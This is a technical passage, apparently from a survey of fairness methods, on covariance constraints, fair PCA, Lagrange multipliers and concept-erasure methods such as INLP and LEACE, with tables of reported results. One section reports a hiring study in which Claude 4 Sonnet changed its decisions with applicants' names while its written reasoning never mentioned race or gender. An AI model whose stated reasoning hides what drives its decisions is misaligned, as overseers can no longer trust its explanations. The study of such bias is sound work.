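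| Police stops | Separate cutoffs (Hardt and colleagues) | 0.722 | 2 points | 6 points |

These were logistic regressions with 5 and 19 features, and the relaxation tends to work for such simple models. The results therefore don't contradict those of Lohaus and colleagues, who found its clearest failures mostly in flexible models.

Results from different papers are hard to rank because even their unconstrained gaps differ. On Adult, the gap is 18 points in Zafar and colleagues' logistic regression, 25 points in Lohaus and colleagues' linear model and 39 points in Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's logistic regression. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic did not test a covariance penalty. On Adult, their method performed similarly to the one from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, which retrains the model repeatedly. With logistic regression, both left a gap of 1 point, at accuracies of 83.0% and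 83.3%.

In Lin and Booth's 2026 results, some parity gaps also remained after training with the true attribute. The head-to-head tests of the covariance limit described here date from 2019 and 2020 and used small models, so they are weak evidence of how it would rank on large networks. The limit is still a reasonable first choice for a simple model that is not allowed to use s at decision time, provided the designer measures acceptance rates at the cutoff in use. If a gap in those rates remains, SearchFair can target it directly without needing s for new applicants.

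## Applying the constraint while the representation is learned

A covariance limit on a classifier covers only that classifier's score. A designer can cover every linear score that others may later compute from z by imposing the limit while choosing the representation. The simplest case is **principal component analysis** (PCA), which compresses data by keeping only the few perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. If the columns of a matrix V are k of these directions, each of length 1, the representation of a centred input x is z = Vᵀx.

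### From a quadratic limit to a linear one

Let d be the difference between the two groups' mean inputs, this time without rescaling it to length 1. The groups' mean representations then differ by Vᵀd, and the squared length of that gap is

‖Vᵀd‖² = dᵀVVᵀd = dᵀPd, where P = VVᵀ

The limit ‖Vᵀd‖² ≤ ε is quadratic in V but linear in P = VVᵀ, because ‖Vᵀd‖² equals dᵀPd, a weighted sum of the entries of P. The variance that PCA maximizes is also linear in P, since it equals tr(PΣ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

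Suppose the two coordinates in the four-résumé example are inputs, and PCA keeps one direction. Ordinary PCA gives (0.53, 0.85), which is close to the sensitive direction (0.6, 0.8). It keeps 87% of the variance and leaves a squared gap of 24.8 between the group means. With ε = 0, the only possible direction is (0.8, −0.6), which keeps 13% of the variance.

P must be a projection, with k eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Such matrices do not form a convex set, so Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, allow any eigenvalues between 0 and 1 that add up to at most k. This relaxation turns the problem into a semidefinite program (SDP), and they use the k leading eigenvectors of its solution P as the columns of V.

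Olfat and Aswani prove that this relaxation recovers ordinary PCA when there is no fairness limit. The relaxation is also exact when the only limit is the one on dᵀPd. The relaxed set has no straight edges, so adding one linear constraint creates no new corners, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner.

Their second condition is harder to handle. Groups with equal means may still differ in spread, so Olfat and Aswani also compare the groups' covariance matrices. Let Q be the difference between these matrices. The largest difference between the groups' variances along any direction of z is the largest absolute eigenvalue of VᵀQV, which is not linear in P. They therefore choose a number φ at least as large as any absolute eigenvalue of Q, so that φI + Q and φI − Q have no negative eigenvalues. The SDP then maximizes

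variance kept − μt

where t is at least the largest eigenvalue of P(φI + Q)P and of P(φI − Q)P. For a true projection, the smallest such t is φ plus the largest variance difference. The covariance condition is thus a penalty with weight μ, while the mean condition is a hard limit.

Exact equality of the two groups' covariances may be impossible. If one group varies more than the other in every direction, it also varies more after any projection. *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (2023) replaces exact matching with a definition of fair PCA that at least one projection always satisfies.

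### The guarantee and the results

Olfat and Aswani measure unfairness by how well a classifier can recover s from z. For each classifier and cutoff, they compute the share of each group (s = 0 and s = 1) that the classifier labels as s = 1, then take the absolute difference between the two shares. Their measure Δ is the largest such difference over all cutoffs and all classifiers in a family, such as linear classifiers. It is 0 if no classifier in the family can tell the groups apart and 1 if one separates them perfectly.

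If someone later predicts y from z with a classifier from the same family, the acceptance rates of the two groups differ by at most Δ, because Δ bounds that difference for every classifier in the family, whatever it is meant to predict. A Δ for linear classifiers does not bound the difference for nonlinear ones.

The true Δ can also exceed the Δ measured on a sample. With five components, 10,000 people and 95% confidence, Olfat and Aswani's bound allows an excess of up to 22 percentage points for linear classifiers. Lowering that limit below 5 points requires nearly 200,000 people.

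The experiments used 15 datasets, with five components and ε = 0. The table shows four of the datasets. Each cell lists results for ordinary PCA, PCA with the mean limit, and PCA with both conditions, in that order. The variance shares come from the training data and the Δ values from the test data. The linear and curved classifiers are support vector machines.

| Dataset | Variance kept | Δ, linear | Δ, curved |
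| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 11% → 9% → 5% | 0.54 → 0.14 → 0.07 | 0.54 → 0.35 → 0.15 |
| German Credit | 11% → 11% → 9% | 0.21 → 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.33 → 0.29 |
| Recidivism | 56% → 47% → 39% | 0.24 → 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.16 → 0.21 |
| Wine quality | 50% → 37% → 10% | 0.97 → 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.96 → 0.51 → 0.13 |

The mean limit provides most of the protection against linear classifiers that try to identify the group. The covariance penalty makes the group considerably harder for nonlinear classifiers to identify on Adult and the wine data, but it also removes much of the remaining variance. On the recidivism data, the penalty reduces the variance and makes the group slightly easier for the nonlinear classifier to identify.

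Olfat and Aswani also tried a task that involves no prediction. An insurer might group customers by daily activity, as recorded by a wearable sensor, and set rates by group. Using data on about 6,000 women, 36% of them over 40, they reduced the activity records to five components and sorted the women into three clusters. After ordinary PCA, the share of women over 40 was 43%, 33% and 9% in the three clusters. After PCA with both conditions, it was between 36% and 37% in each.

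For several sensitive attributes, one can repeat the conditions for each. If the attributes are sex and race, this makes the representation fair to women and to a racial minority, but not necessarily to women of that minority. Olfat and Aswani suggest adding the combination as another attribute.

### Objections to matching means and covariances

Olfat later co-wrote *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which criticizes the SDP. The paper's first objection is that two groups can have the same mean and covariance but different distributions. In its three-dimensional example, one group forms a single elongated cloud and the other forms two separate clumps at the ends of the same line. The SDP has nothing to correct, and the clumps remain visible after the projection.

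Their alternative limits the **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD), which compares the groups' averages over a very large class of nonlinear functions. It is computed from pairs of people as the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups. With the kernel they use, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. They search directly over V, raising a penalty on MMD until MMD falls below a tolerance. This avoids the relaxation, but the problem is not convex, and only a local optimum is guaranteed.

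The second objection is that relaxing the rank constraint loses explained variance. On German Credit with k = 10, Lee and colleagues found that a significant part of the variance lay along the eleventh and later eigenvectors of P, which the method discards in its last step.

The penalty term partly explains this. A true projection that matches the covariances perfectly has t = φ. A matrix P that gives a weight of ½ to each of 2k directions has a t of at most φ/2, however much the groups differ along those directions, because P appears twice in the product. So the SDP can lower its penalty by spreading P's weight over many directions instead of finding fair ones.

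The table compares the methods at their stricter settings with two components. Each cell lists the results for ordinary PCA, the SDP and the MMD method, in that order. The parity gap is that of a nonlinear classifier trained on z to predict the task label.

| Dataset | Variance kept | Squared MMD | Parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 39%, 34%, 12% | 0.092, 0.011, 0.002 | 29, 10, 6 points |
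| German Credit | 11%, 7%, 9% | 0.147, 0.015, 0.016 | 12, 3, 2 points |
| Adult | 8%, 4%, 6% | 0.349, 0.005, 0.005 | 20, 1, 1 points |

On German Credit and Adult, the MMD method kept more variance than the SDP at about the same discrepancy. On COMPAS, its strict setting lost most of the variance. A looser setting kept 34% of the variance, as much as the SDP, with half the discrepancy and a parity gap of 12 points. The MMD method was also much faster on artificial data, where the SDP's running time rose steeply between 20 and 100 features.

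The results with ten components are less encouraging for both methods. On Adult, three of the four fair versions reduced the squared discrepancy to about 0.005, but the parity gap only fell from 16 points to 13 or 14. The MMD method's strict setting reduced the gap to 7 points, but task accuracy fell from 94% to 86%. On German Credit, the gap stayed at 12 points for three of the four fair versions, whose classifiers were 99.93% accurate. A classifier that reproduces the labels almost perfectly also reproduces the gap in the labels, and a small discrepancy evidently doesn't prevent this.

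If only the means matter and ε is zero, the SDP is unnecessary. In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) restrict the search to directions perpendicular to d and run ordinary PCA there, which takes the same amount of computation as standard PCA. They prove that the result hides s from every classifier when the groups are Gaussian with identical covariance matrices. To trade some fairness for accuracy, they append a shrunken copy of the ordinary PCA representation. As they acknowledge, the combined representation then contains all the original information, and the method relies on later models being trained with a penalty on large weights, because anyone who trains without the penalty can undo the shrinking.

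"Fair PCA" also refers to methods that aim to reconstruct every group's data about equally well. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (Xu, Yang and Wood, 2026) penalizes the worst group's excess reconstruction error, measured against the best projection for that group alone. This penalty does not limit how much z reveals about s.

### Covariance penalties in neural networks

A neural network computes z from x through many layers, so there is no matrix P to optimize. The usual method is to add a penalty to the training loss:

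task loss + λ‖cov(z, s)‖²

Training software estimates the covariance from each batch of examples and adjusts all the layers to reduce the sum.

Small batches overstate the size of the covariance, just as a linear fit overstates R² on its own data. With 128 coordinates and a batch of 256 people, a whitened representation that is independent of s would seem to explain about half the variance in s. The noise grows with the variance of z, which further pushes the network to shrink z. One remedy is to estimate the covariance separately on two halves of the batch and penalize the inner product of the two estimates, in which the noise averages to zero.

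Researchers often apply the penalty to the network's output instead of z. In *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) train networks that recommend one of several treatments to each person. They penalize the average squared covariance between s and the output coordinates. They also train an adversary, a second network that learns to predict s from the last hidden layer while the first network learns to prevent it. Adversarial training can be unstable, and the covariance term is meant to stabilize it.

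Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, used the same combination for predictions about members of a Slovak social network, with region as the sensitive attribute. In one of their two samples, the parity gap fell from 9.1 points to 0.5, while accuracy fell from 70.4% to 70.1%. Removing either the adversary or the covariance term left a larger gap. A penalty on the output protects only that output, so anyone who reuses z for another task has to rely on the adversarial training.

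Dai and Wang penalize the absolute covariance, which behaves differently from the squared covariance near zero. Suppose the task loss falls by g for each unit of covariance. A squared penalty then leaves a covariance of g/(2λ), which is never zero, whereas an absolute penalty brings the covariance to zero as soon as λ exceeds g.

Neither version detects nonlinear dependence. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Kong and Jiang, 2025) instead uses distance covariance, which is zero only when z and s are independent. It also rewards distance covariance between z and y, to keep z useful for the task. Doubling z increases its distance covariance with s, so this penalty has the same problem with scale. The paper's statement that no function of z can have a larger distance covariance with s than z itself is therefore wrong.

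### A fixed weight or an adapting multiplier

A designer who wants a tolerance of ε = 0.01 has to find the weight λ that produces it. In the worked Gaussian example, where the unconstrained score had an R² of 0.64, the designer can calculate λ from the slope of the trade-off curve. If the designer maximizes R² minus λ times the squared correlation with s, the weights are as follows.

| Tolerance ε | Weight λ that produces it |
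| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 20 |

These numbers hold only for that example. In a real network, nobody knows the curve in advance, and the right weight depends on the architecture as well as the data. Dai and Wang set the weight on their covariance term to 100 for one type of network and 2 for another.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalty weights are the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs. They also point out that a designer can relax a requirement unnoticed by lowering its weight, because this looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising a stated ε is visible.

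Too large a penalty weight can make training collapse, because a network that gives everyone the same answer has an output with zero covariance with any variable. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) compares fairness penalties with a network layer that forces the outputs to meet the fairness limit. On FairFace, a set of face photographs, five different architectures trained with the penalty all had the same accuracy, 0.551, which suggests that they collapsed in this way. With the layer, the same architectures had accuracies between 0.670 and 0.777.

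The alternative that Ramirez and colleagues use as their illustration is a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training. After each step, the software updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(‖cov(z, s)‖² − ε))

Here η is a small step size. λ grows while the covariance is above the tolerance, which puts more weight on fairness, and shrinks once the covariance falls below it, which shifts weight back to the task. The designer chooses ε directly, and setting η to zero recovers the fixed penalty. On a classification task with a limit on the average prediction, this method hit the target for step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, while none of the fixed weights on the same grid did.

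For some problems, no fixed weight works. Ramirez and colleagues minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The solution is where sin x = ε. But the penalized sum cos x + λ sin x always has its minimum at one end of the interval, where either the limit is violated or cos x is at its largest. The Gaussian trade-off curve avoids this problem because it has the required curvature everywhere, so each tolerance has its own weight. A deep network's trade-off curve is not guaranteed to have this property.

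The multiplier λ tends to overshoot, which makes both it and the covariance swing back and forth. Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped update to solve the cosine problem. *AL-CoLe* (2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty on the violation. In a fairness experiment, this smoothed out the swings, and the final model met the constraints better and was slightly more accurate than one trained with the plain multiplier.

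### Moving information out of a frozen direction

Some designers compute the sensitive direction once, freeze it, and continue training with a projection that removes it. This fails if the attribute helps with the task. Suppose s lies along the first coordinate of z when the designer fits the projection. The classifier then receives nothing from the first coordinate, so encoding s there no longer lowers the task loss. But any trace of s that the encoder (the part of the network that computes z) writes to the second coordinate still reaches the classifier and lowers the loss, so training strengthens it. Eventually s may be fully readable from the second coordinate, even though the projection still removes the first.

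Penalizing the whole vector cov(z, s) closes this loophole because the penalty covers every direction and uses the current z. Kaneko and Bollegala recomputed the gender direction after each pass through the data, which served the same purpose. But training can also encode s nonlinearly. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a quadratic probe recovered a concept after a linear projection had removed it.

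*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) refits the erasing projection every five epochs (passes through the training data). The network compresses an image into 128 numbers and sends them over a noisy channel to a receiver. On CelebA, the receiver predicts whether the person is smiling, and an attacker tries to predict the person's sex. On FairFace, the task is to predict gender, and the sensitive attribute is race. The projection equalizes the groups' means separately for each task label, which is closer to equalized odds than to demographic parity. The receiver doesn't know the true label, so it makes a first guess and uses the projection for that label.

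| Dataset | Task accuracy, projection refitted during training | Task accuracy, erasure after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 0.863 | 0.607 |
| FairFace | 0.756 | 0.527 |

Eid and colleagues used the same architecture and the same five random seeds for both methods. The drop from applying the projection after training is surprisingly large, given that with two groups the projection removes only one of 128 dimensions for each label. Much of the drop could be due to the classifier having learned from unprojected representations without ever adjusting to the projected ones. If so, retraining only the classifier would remedy it with less computation than refitting the projection throughout training.

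The evidence that refitting hides the attribute is much weaker. On CelebA, a linear probe predicted the person's sex correctly 53.8% of the time with the refitted projection and 50.2% of the time with erasure after training. But there was little to remove, since a nonlinear attacker reached only 56.9% even on the unprotected network, less than the 58% possible from knowing only whether the person is smiling. When Eid and colleagues switched off every privacy term, the nonlinear attacker did no better than against the full system (55.3% in both cases). The linear probe scored slightly lower in the versions without the projection (about 52%) than in those with it (53% and 54%).

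They also tested an attribute that is easier to detect, sorting speakers into ten groups by the sound of their voices. The attacker guessed the group correctly 22.6% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the unprotected network, a difference that could be due to chance. Task accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.3%.

The linear probe's higher score on CelebA may be due to the encoder changing between refits of the projection. The last projection therefore fits a slightly older version of the encoder, whereas erasure after training fits the final one. A designer can correct this mismatch by freezing the encoder, refitting the projection and then retraining the classifier on the projected representation.

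## Removing the sensitive direction from a finished representation

Once training has finished, a designer can freeze the encoder and edit the representations it produces. The simplest edit subtracts from each representation its projection onto the sensitive direction d:

z′ = z − d(dᵀz)/‖d‖²

Every edited representation has zero component along d, so the edit satisfies the constraint with ε = 0. The edit requires no retraining, which makes it attractive for large pretrained models.

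Subtracting only part of the projection has the scaling problem described earlier. If d is the difference between the group means and the designer subtracts 90% of the projection onto d, the squared covariance with s falls by 99%, but the R² of a linear probe does not change.

### Which vector to remove

Projecting out d, the difference between the group means, makes the means equal, because the difference becomes d − d(dᵀd)/‖d‖² = 0. Projecting out some other vector w changes the difference to d − w(wᵀd)/‖w‖², which is zero only when w is parallel to d.

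The weight vector of a classifier trained to predict s usually points in a different direction from d, so using it as w usually leaves some difference between the group means. In the four-résumé example, the best probe has weights proportional to (2, 1) and separates the women from the men perfectly. Removing that direction moves Ana and Dan to (0, 0), Bea to (−1, 2) and Carl to (1, −2). The group means still differ, and a new probe reaches an R² of 0.5.

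*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeats the step. Its method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for s and removes the classifier's weight vector from the data, then repeats this with a new classifier until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group. For a yes-or-no attribute, each round removes one dimension. In the résumé example, the second round removes the only dimension left, and all four applicants end up at the origin.

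Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on 393,423 online biographies, predicting each person's profession from an embedding computed by BERT. They ran 300 rounds, training each gender classifier on people from a single profession. Accuracy on the 28 professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The difference in accuracy between women and men in the same profession, taken as a root mean square over professions, fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

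Removing ten learned directions from word embeddings lowered the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 54.4%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender is encoded in dozens to hundreds of directions. That number probably depends on which directions their classifiers happened to learn, since removing d alone equalizes the means of the two groups.

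Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain why the classifiers don't find d. When a support vector machine can separate two groups, only the points at the edges of the groups determine its weights, while the group means depend on every point. In their tests, removing the mean difference once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

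INLP raised the correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and human judgments from 0.373 to 0.489, while removing the mean difference left it unchanged. The gain had nothing to do with gender, since Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by removing random directions after the mean difference.

### Why zero cross-covariance is the exact condition

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for convex losses, a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its cross-covariance with s is zero.

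One half of the proof uses convexity. Under a convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss, a linear predictor's average loss within a group is at least its loss at the group's mean representation. Zero cross-covariance gives all groups the same mean, so the predictor does no better than one that always outputs its value at that mean.

For the other half, take a logistic model that gives everyone the same probability p of having s = 1, where p is the true share. The derivative of its loss with respect to the weights is

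E[(p − s)z] = −cov(z, s)

If the cross-covariance is not zero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

The theorem does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex measure. In the earlier example, the two groups had equal average scores, but 50% of group A and 90% of group B scored above zero. Logistic regression learns nothing from such a score, yet guessing "B" for positive scores and "A" for the rest is right 70% of the time if the groups are equally large. Haghighatkhah and colleagues worry about outliers, like the few very low scores that pulled down group B's average, and propose replacing the mean with a kind of multidimensional median. This guarantees a minimum number of classification errors, but the median takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

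### The smallest edit that works

An affine edit has the form z′ = Pz + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. The cross-covariance of z′ with s is Pc, where c = cov(z, s), so the edit guards s exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the zero matrix, which erases all the information in z. Belrose and colleagues look for the P and b that satisfy it with the smallest mean squared distance between z′ and z.

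Their solution, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), whitens the representation, removes its projection onto the whitened cross-covariance, and reverses the whitening:

z′ = z − Σ^(1/2) uuᵀ Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of z, and u is the unit vector along Σ^(−1/2)c. With one attribute, multiplying this out gives a simpler formula. If ŝ is the best linear prediction of s from z, and s̄ is the mean of s, then

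z′ = z − c(ŝ − s̄)/Var(ŝ)

LEACE thus regresses each coordinate of z on ŝ and keeps the residual. Any linear function of z has the same covariance with ŝ as with s, so the edited coordinates are uncorrelated with s exactly when they are uncorrelated with ŝ. The residual is the linear function of z closest to the original coordinate that meets this condition. Because this holds for each coordinate separately, the same edit is optimal however the coordinates are weighted. If the true s is available for everyone, one can regress on s instead, which changes the data less and gives the residuals that Komiyama and colleagues use.

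For the four résumés, c is (0.75, 1), and ŝ equals s exactly, with a variance of 0.25. Ana's ŝ is 0.5 above the average, so LEACE subtracts 2c = (1.5, 2) from her representation. The table compares the edits.

| Applicant | Original | Probe weights removed | d removed | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.5, −1) |
| Bea | (1, 3) | (−1, 2) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.5, 1) |
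| Carl | (−1, −3) | (1, −2) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.5, −1) |
| Dan | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Mean squared change | | 5 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| R² of a new linear probe | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Removing d moves each point along d to the line perpendicular to d. LEACE also moves each point along d, but to the line where the original probe's prediction equals the average, which makes it an oblique projection.

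The saving is small here, but it can be large. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which z₁ and s are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and z₂ = z₁ + s. The group means differ only in z₂, so removing d sets z₂ to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces z₂ with z₁, the part of z₂ that is independent of s, which halves the change to 1.

### LEACE in practice

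Belrose and colleagues also used the biographies. LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the typical gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because LEACE equalizes the means over the whole population, while the gap is measured within each profession.

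Another experiment used INLP and LEACE to erase part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from BERT's representations. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of the information readable, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

They then erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so they fitted the edits from the first layer to the last. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that removed the same kind of information. Removing random directions had no visible effect. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to LEACE doing less collateral damage. However, their orthogonal method also omitted the constant b,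 so some of its damage may come from shifting the average representation.

Oblique projections can lengthen vectors, and at some layers of some models LEACE made the representations grow until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by averaging the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix. The averaged matrix still guards s because both matrices map c to zero.

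Erasing an attribute can also improve performance on a task that the attribute interferes with. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) applied LEACE to finished text embeddings to remove a document's language or source. In one multilingual search, the share of documents whose counterpart in another language ranked first rose from 0.18 to 0.83. Performance on unrelated benchmarks did not fall. Fan and colleagues caution that the projection also distorts any content correlated with the erased attribute.

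### Keeping the covariance with the task

LEACE does not take the task into account, so it may weaken directions that predict y. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition:

P·cov(z, s) = 0 and P·cov(z, y) = cov(z, y)

Their method, SPLINCE, makes the smallest edit that satisfies both. If y covaries only with the first coordinate in the résumé example, SPLINCE puts Ana and Carl at (1.25, 0) and Bea and Dan at (−1.25, 0).

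LEACE, SPLINCE and removing d all produce the same two pairs of applicants, but in different places. A linear classifier refitted without a penalty on its weights therefore makes the same predictions after any of these edits. Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two projections that remove the same directions. The accuracy lost to exact decorrelation depends only on which directions the edit removes, so SPLINCE cannot recover it.

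The edits do lead to different predictions if the designer penalizes large weights or leaves the model's last layer unchanged. Holstege and colleagues tested the first case by training a classifier to recognize professors' biographies. They varied how strongly the label correlated with gender in the training data, and tested on data without that correlation. As the training correlation grew, SPLINCE became more accurate than LEACE, both overall and on the combination of gender and label with the lowest accuracy.

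They tested the second case on Llama language models with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for its stereotypical gender and another for its factual gender; the factual score distinguishes "waiter" from "waitress". The table shows how much a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds of the model continuing with "he" rather than "she". A value of 1 means no effect. Each cell lists the values for the original model, LEACE and SPLINCE, in that order.

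| Model | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.6, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.7, 12.1, 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.2, 16.3, 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.0, 7.7, 13.4 |

LEACE and SPLINCE both nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. Holstege and colleagues count SPLINCE's larger factual effects as a success. But if the aim is to leave the effect of factual gender unchanged, LEACE came closer on both Llama 2 models, where SPLINCE overshot the original effect by more than half.

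The geometry makes some distortion unavoidable. With one target y and one sensitive attribute s, SPLINCE stretches the whitened data along the target's direction by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the whitened cross-covariances of y and s. This factor is 2 at 30° and 5.8 at 10°. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method can distort embeddings and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

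Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, instead train a transformation of the representation, applied before erasure, so that removing the attribute harms the task less. Across datasets and erasure methods, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 21.89 points on average at comparable leakage. An invertible linear transformation could not have helped a classifier refitted without a penalty, because the erasure would still remove the same information.

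### Deleting a steering vector

Engineers often control language models with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal states to encourage some behaviour. The vector is usually the difference between the average states with and without the behaviour, computed in the same way as d. To suppress the behaviour, engineers subtract from each state its projection onto the vector.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this deletion is the special case of LEACE in which the states have mean zero and identity covariance (μ = 0, Σ = I). The LEACE edit above then reduces to z − c(cᵀz)/‖c‖², and for a yes-or-no attribute c is parallel to d. Subtracting twice the projection reverses the sign of the covariance with the attribute instead of removing it.

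The internal states of real models are rarely white or centred, so deleting the vector changes them more than necessary and shifts their average, though it still equalizes the group means. LEACE is also affine, so engineers can often build it into the model's existing weights without slowing the model down.

### When exact erasure removes everything

Erasing each additional attribute can remove another dimension. If each résumé is represented by two coordinates, erasing both sex and age removes both dimensions unless the two attributes' cross-covariances with the representation are parallel. More generally, if the cross-covariance matrix C = cov(z, s) has as many linearly independent columns as z has coordinates, then PC = 0 implies P = 0, and every representation becomes the same point.

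*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of removing what one embedding shares with another. Four independent factors have correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 with their counterparts in a second embedding. LEACE erases all four, although the second embedding explains only 9% of the variance in each of the last two.

Their alternative removes only the directions whose correlation with the second embedding reaches a threshold τ. With τ between 0.3 and 0.7, it removes the first two factors and keeps the others. This amounts to a positive tolerance of ε = τ², since no linear probe can then explain more than a fraction ε of the variance in any combination of the attributes.

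Erasing only sex and race is unlikely to cause such a collapse. Erasing a categorical attribute with m groups removes at most m − 1 dimensions, and an embedding may have hundreds. The risk arises when a designer tries to erase a long list of attributes or an entire second embedding.

### Race and gender directions in hiring models

Karvonen and Marks tested direction removal on language models that screen job applicants. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

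The instructions worked in simple prompts, but adding a company's name, location and description of its culture brought the bias back. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all conditions, the gaps reached 12 points and favoured Black and female candidates.

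The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To edit a model, they computed the difference between its average internal states for two groups, using a separate set of artificial prompts. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a unit vector u. The edit then moves every state to the midpoint m between the two groups' average projections:

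z′ = z − (uᵀz − m)u

The edit was applied for race and gender at every layer and every token, the unit of text that a model processes. Setting the projections to the midpoint matters because setting them to zero severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, which have unusually large internal states.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all, including when a college affiliation was the only indication of race. In settings where the models had been unbiased, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit's effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, varied by model.

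| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The published edit does not guarantee linear guardedness. Dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the difference in means, and the edit then removes u from the unscaled states, so part of that difference can remain. For example, if the means differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the edit leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.6), which is 45% as long as the original. Applying LEACE at each layer would avoid this. The measured fall in bias is still good evidence that the edit changes decisions, but that evidence covers only Black and White, male and female candidates, assessed without detailed job descriptions.

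The edit also requires access to a model's internal states, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models. An employer using a closed model can remove names instead. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, found that removing names eliminated nearly all of the bias toward women, while instructions to ignore gender failed in all five models. Removing names leaves other clues, such as college affiliation.

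A direction computed for one model may not work for its successor. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) traces hiring bias to alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour to its developers' aims. This training shifted the internal encoding of gender and race toward higher hiring odds and the encoding of disability toward lower odds. Among the OpenAI models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the racial gap went from 2.1 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and there was no measurable gap in 2026. An employer who relies on direction removal should recompute the directions and repeat the bias tests whenever the model changes.

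## When the sensitive direction is estimated from few or noisy labels

A designer computes the sensitive direction from labels for s, which are often scarce or wrong. Shah and colleagues give several reasons. Many organisations never recorded the attribute, and adding it later requires annotation. Survey respondents may hide it for fear of discrimination. Privacy law can also restrict its use, so that the designer gets only labels with random noise deliberately added. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) also cites outdated records and labels guessed by another classifier or from a zip code.

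### How poor labels mislead the constraint

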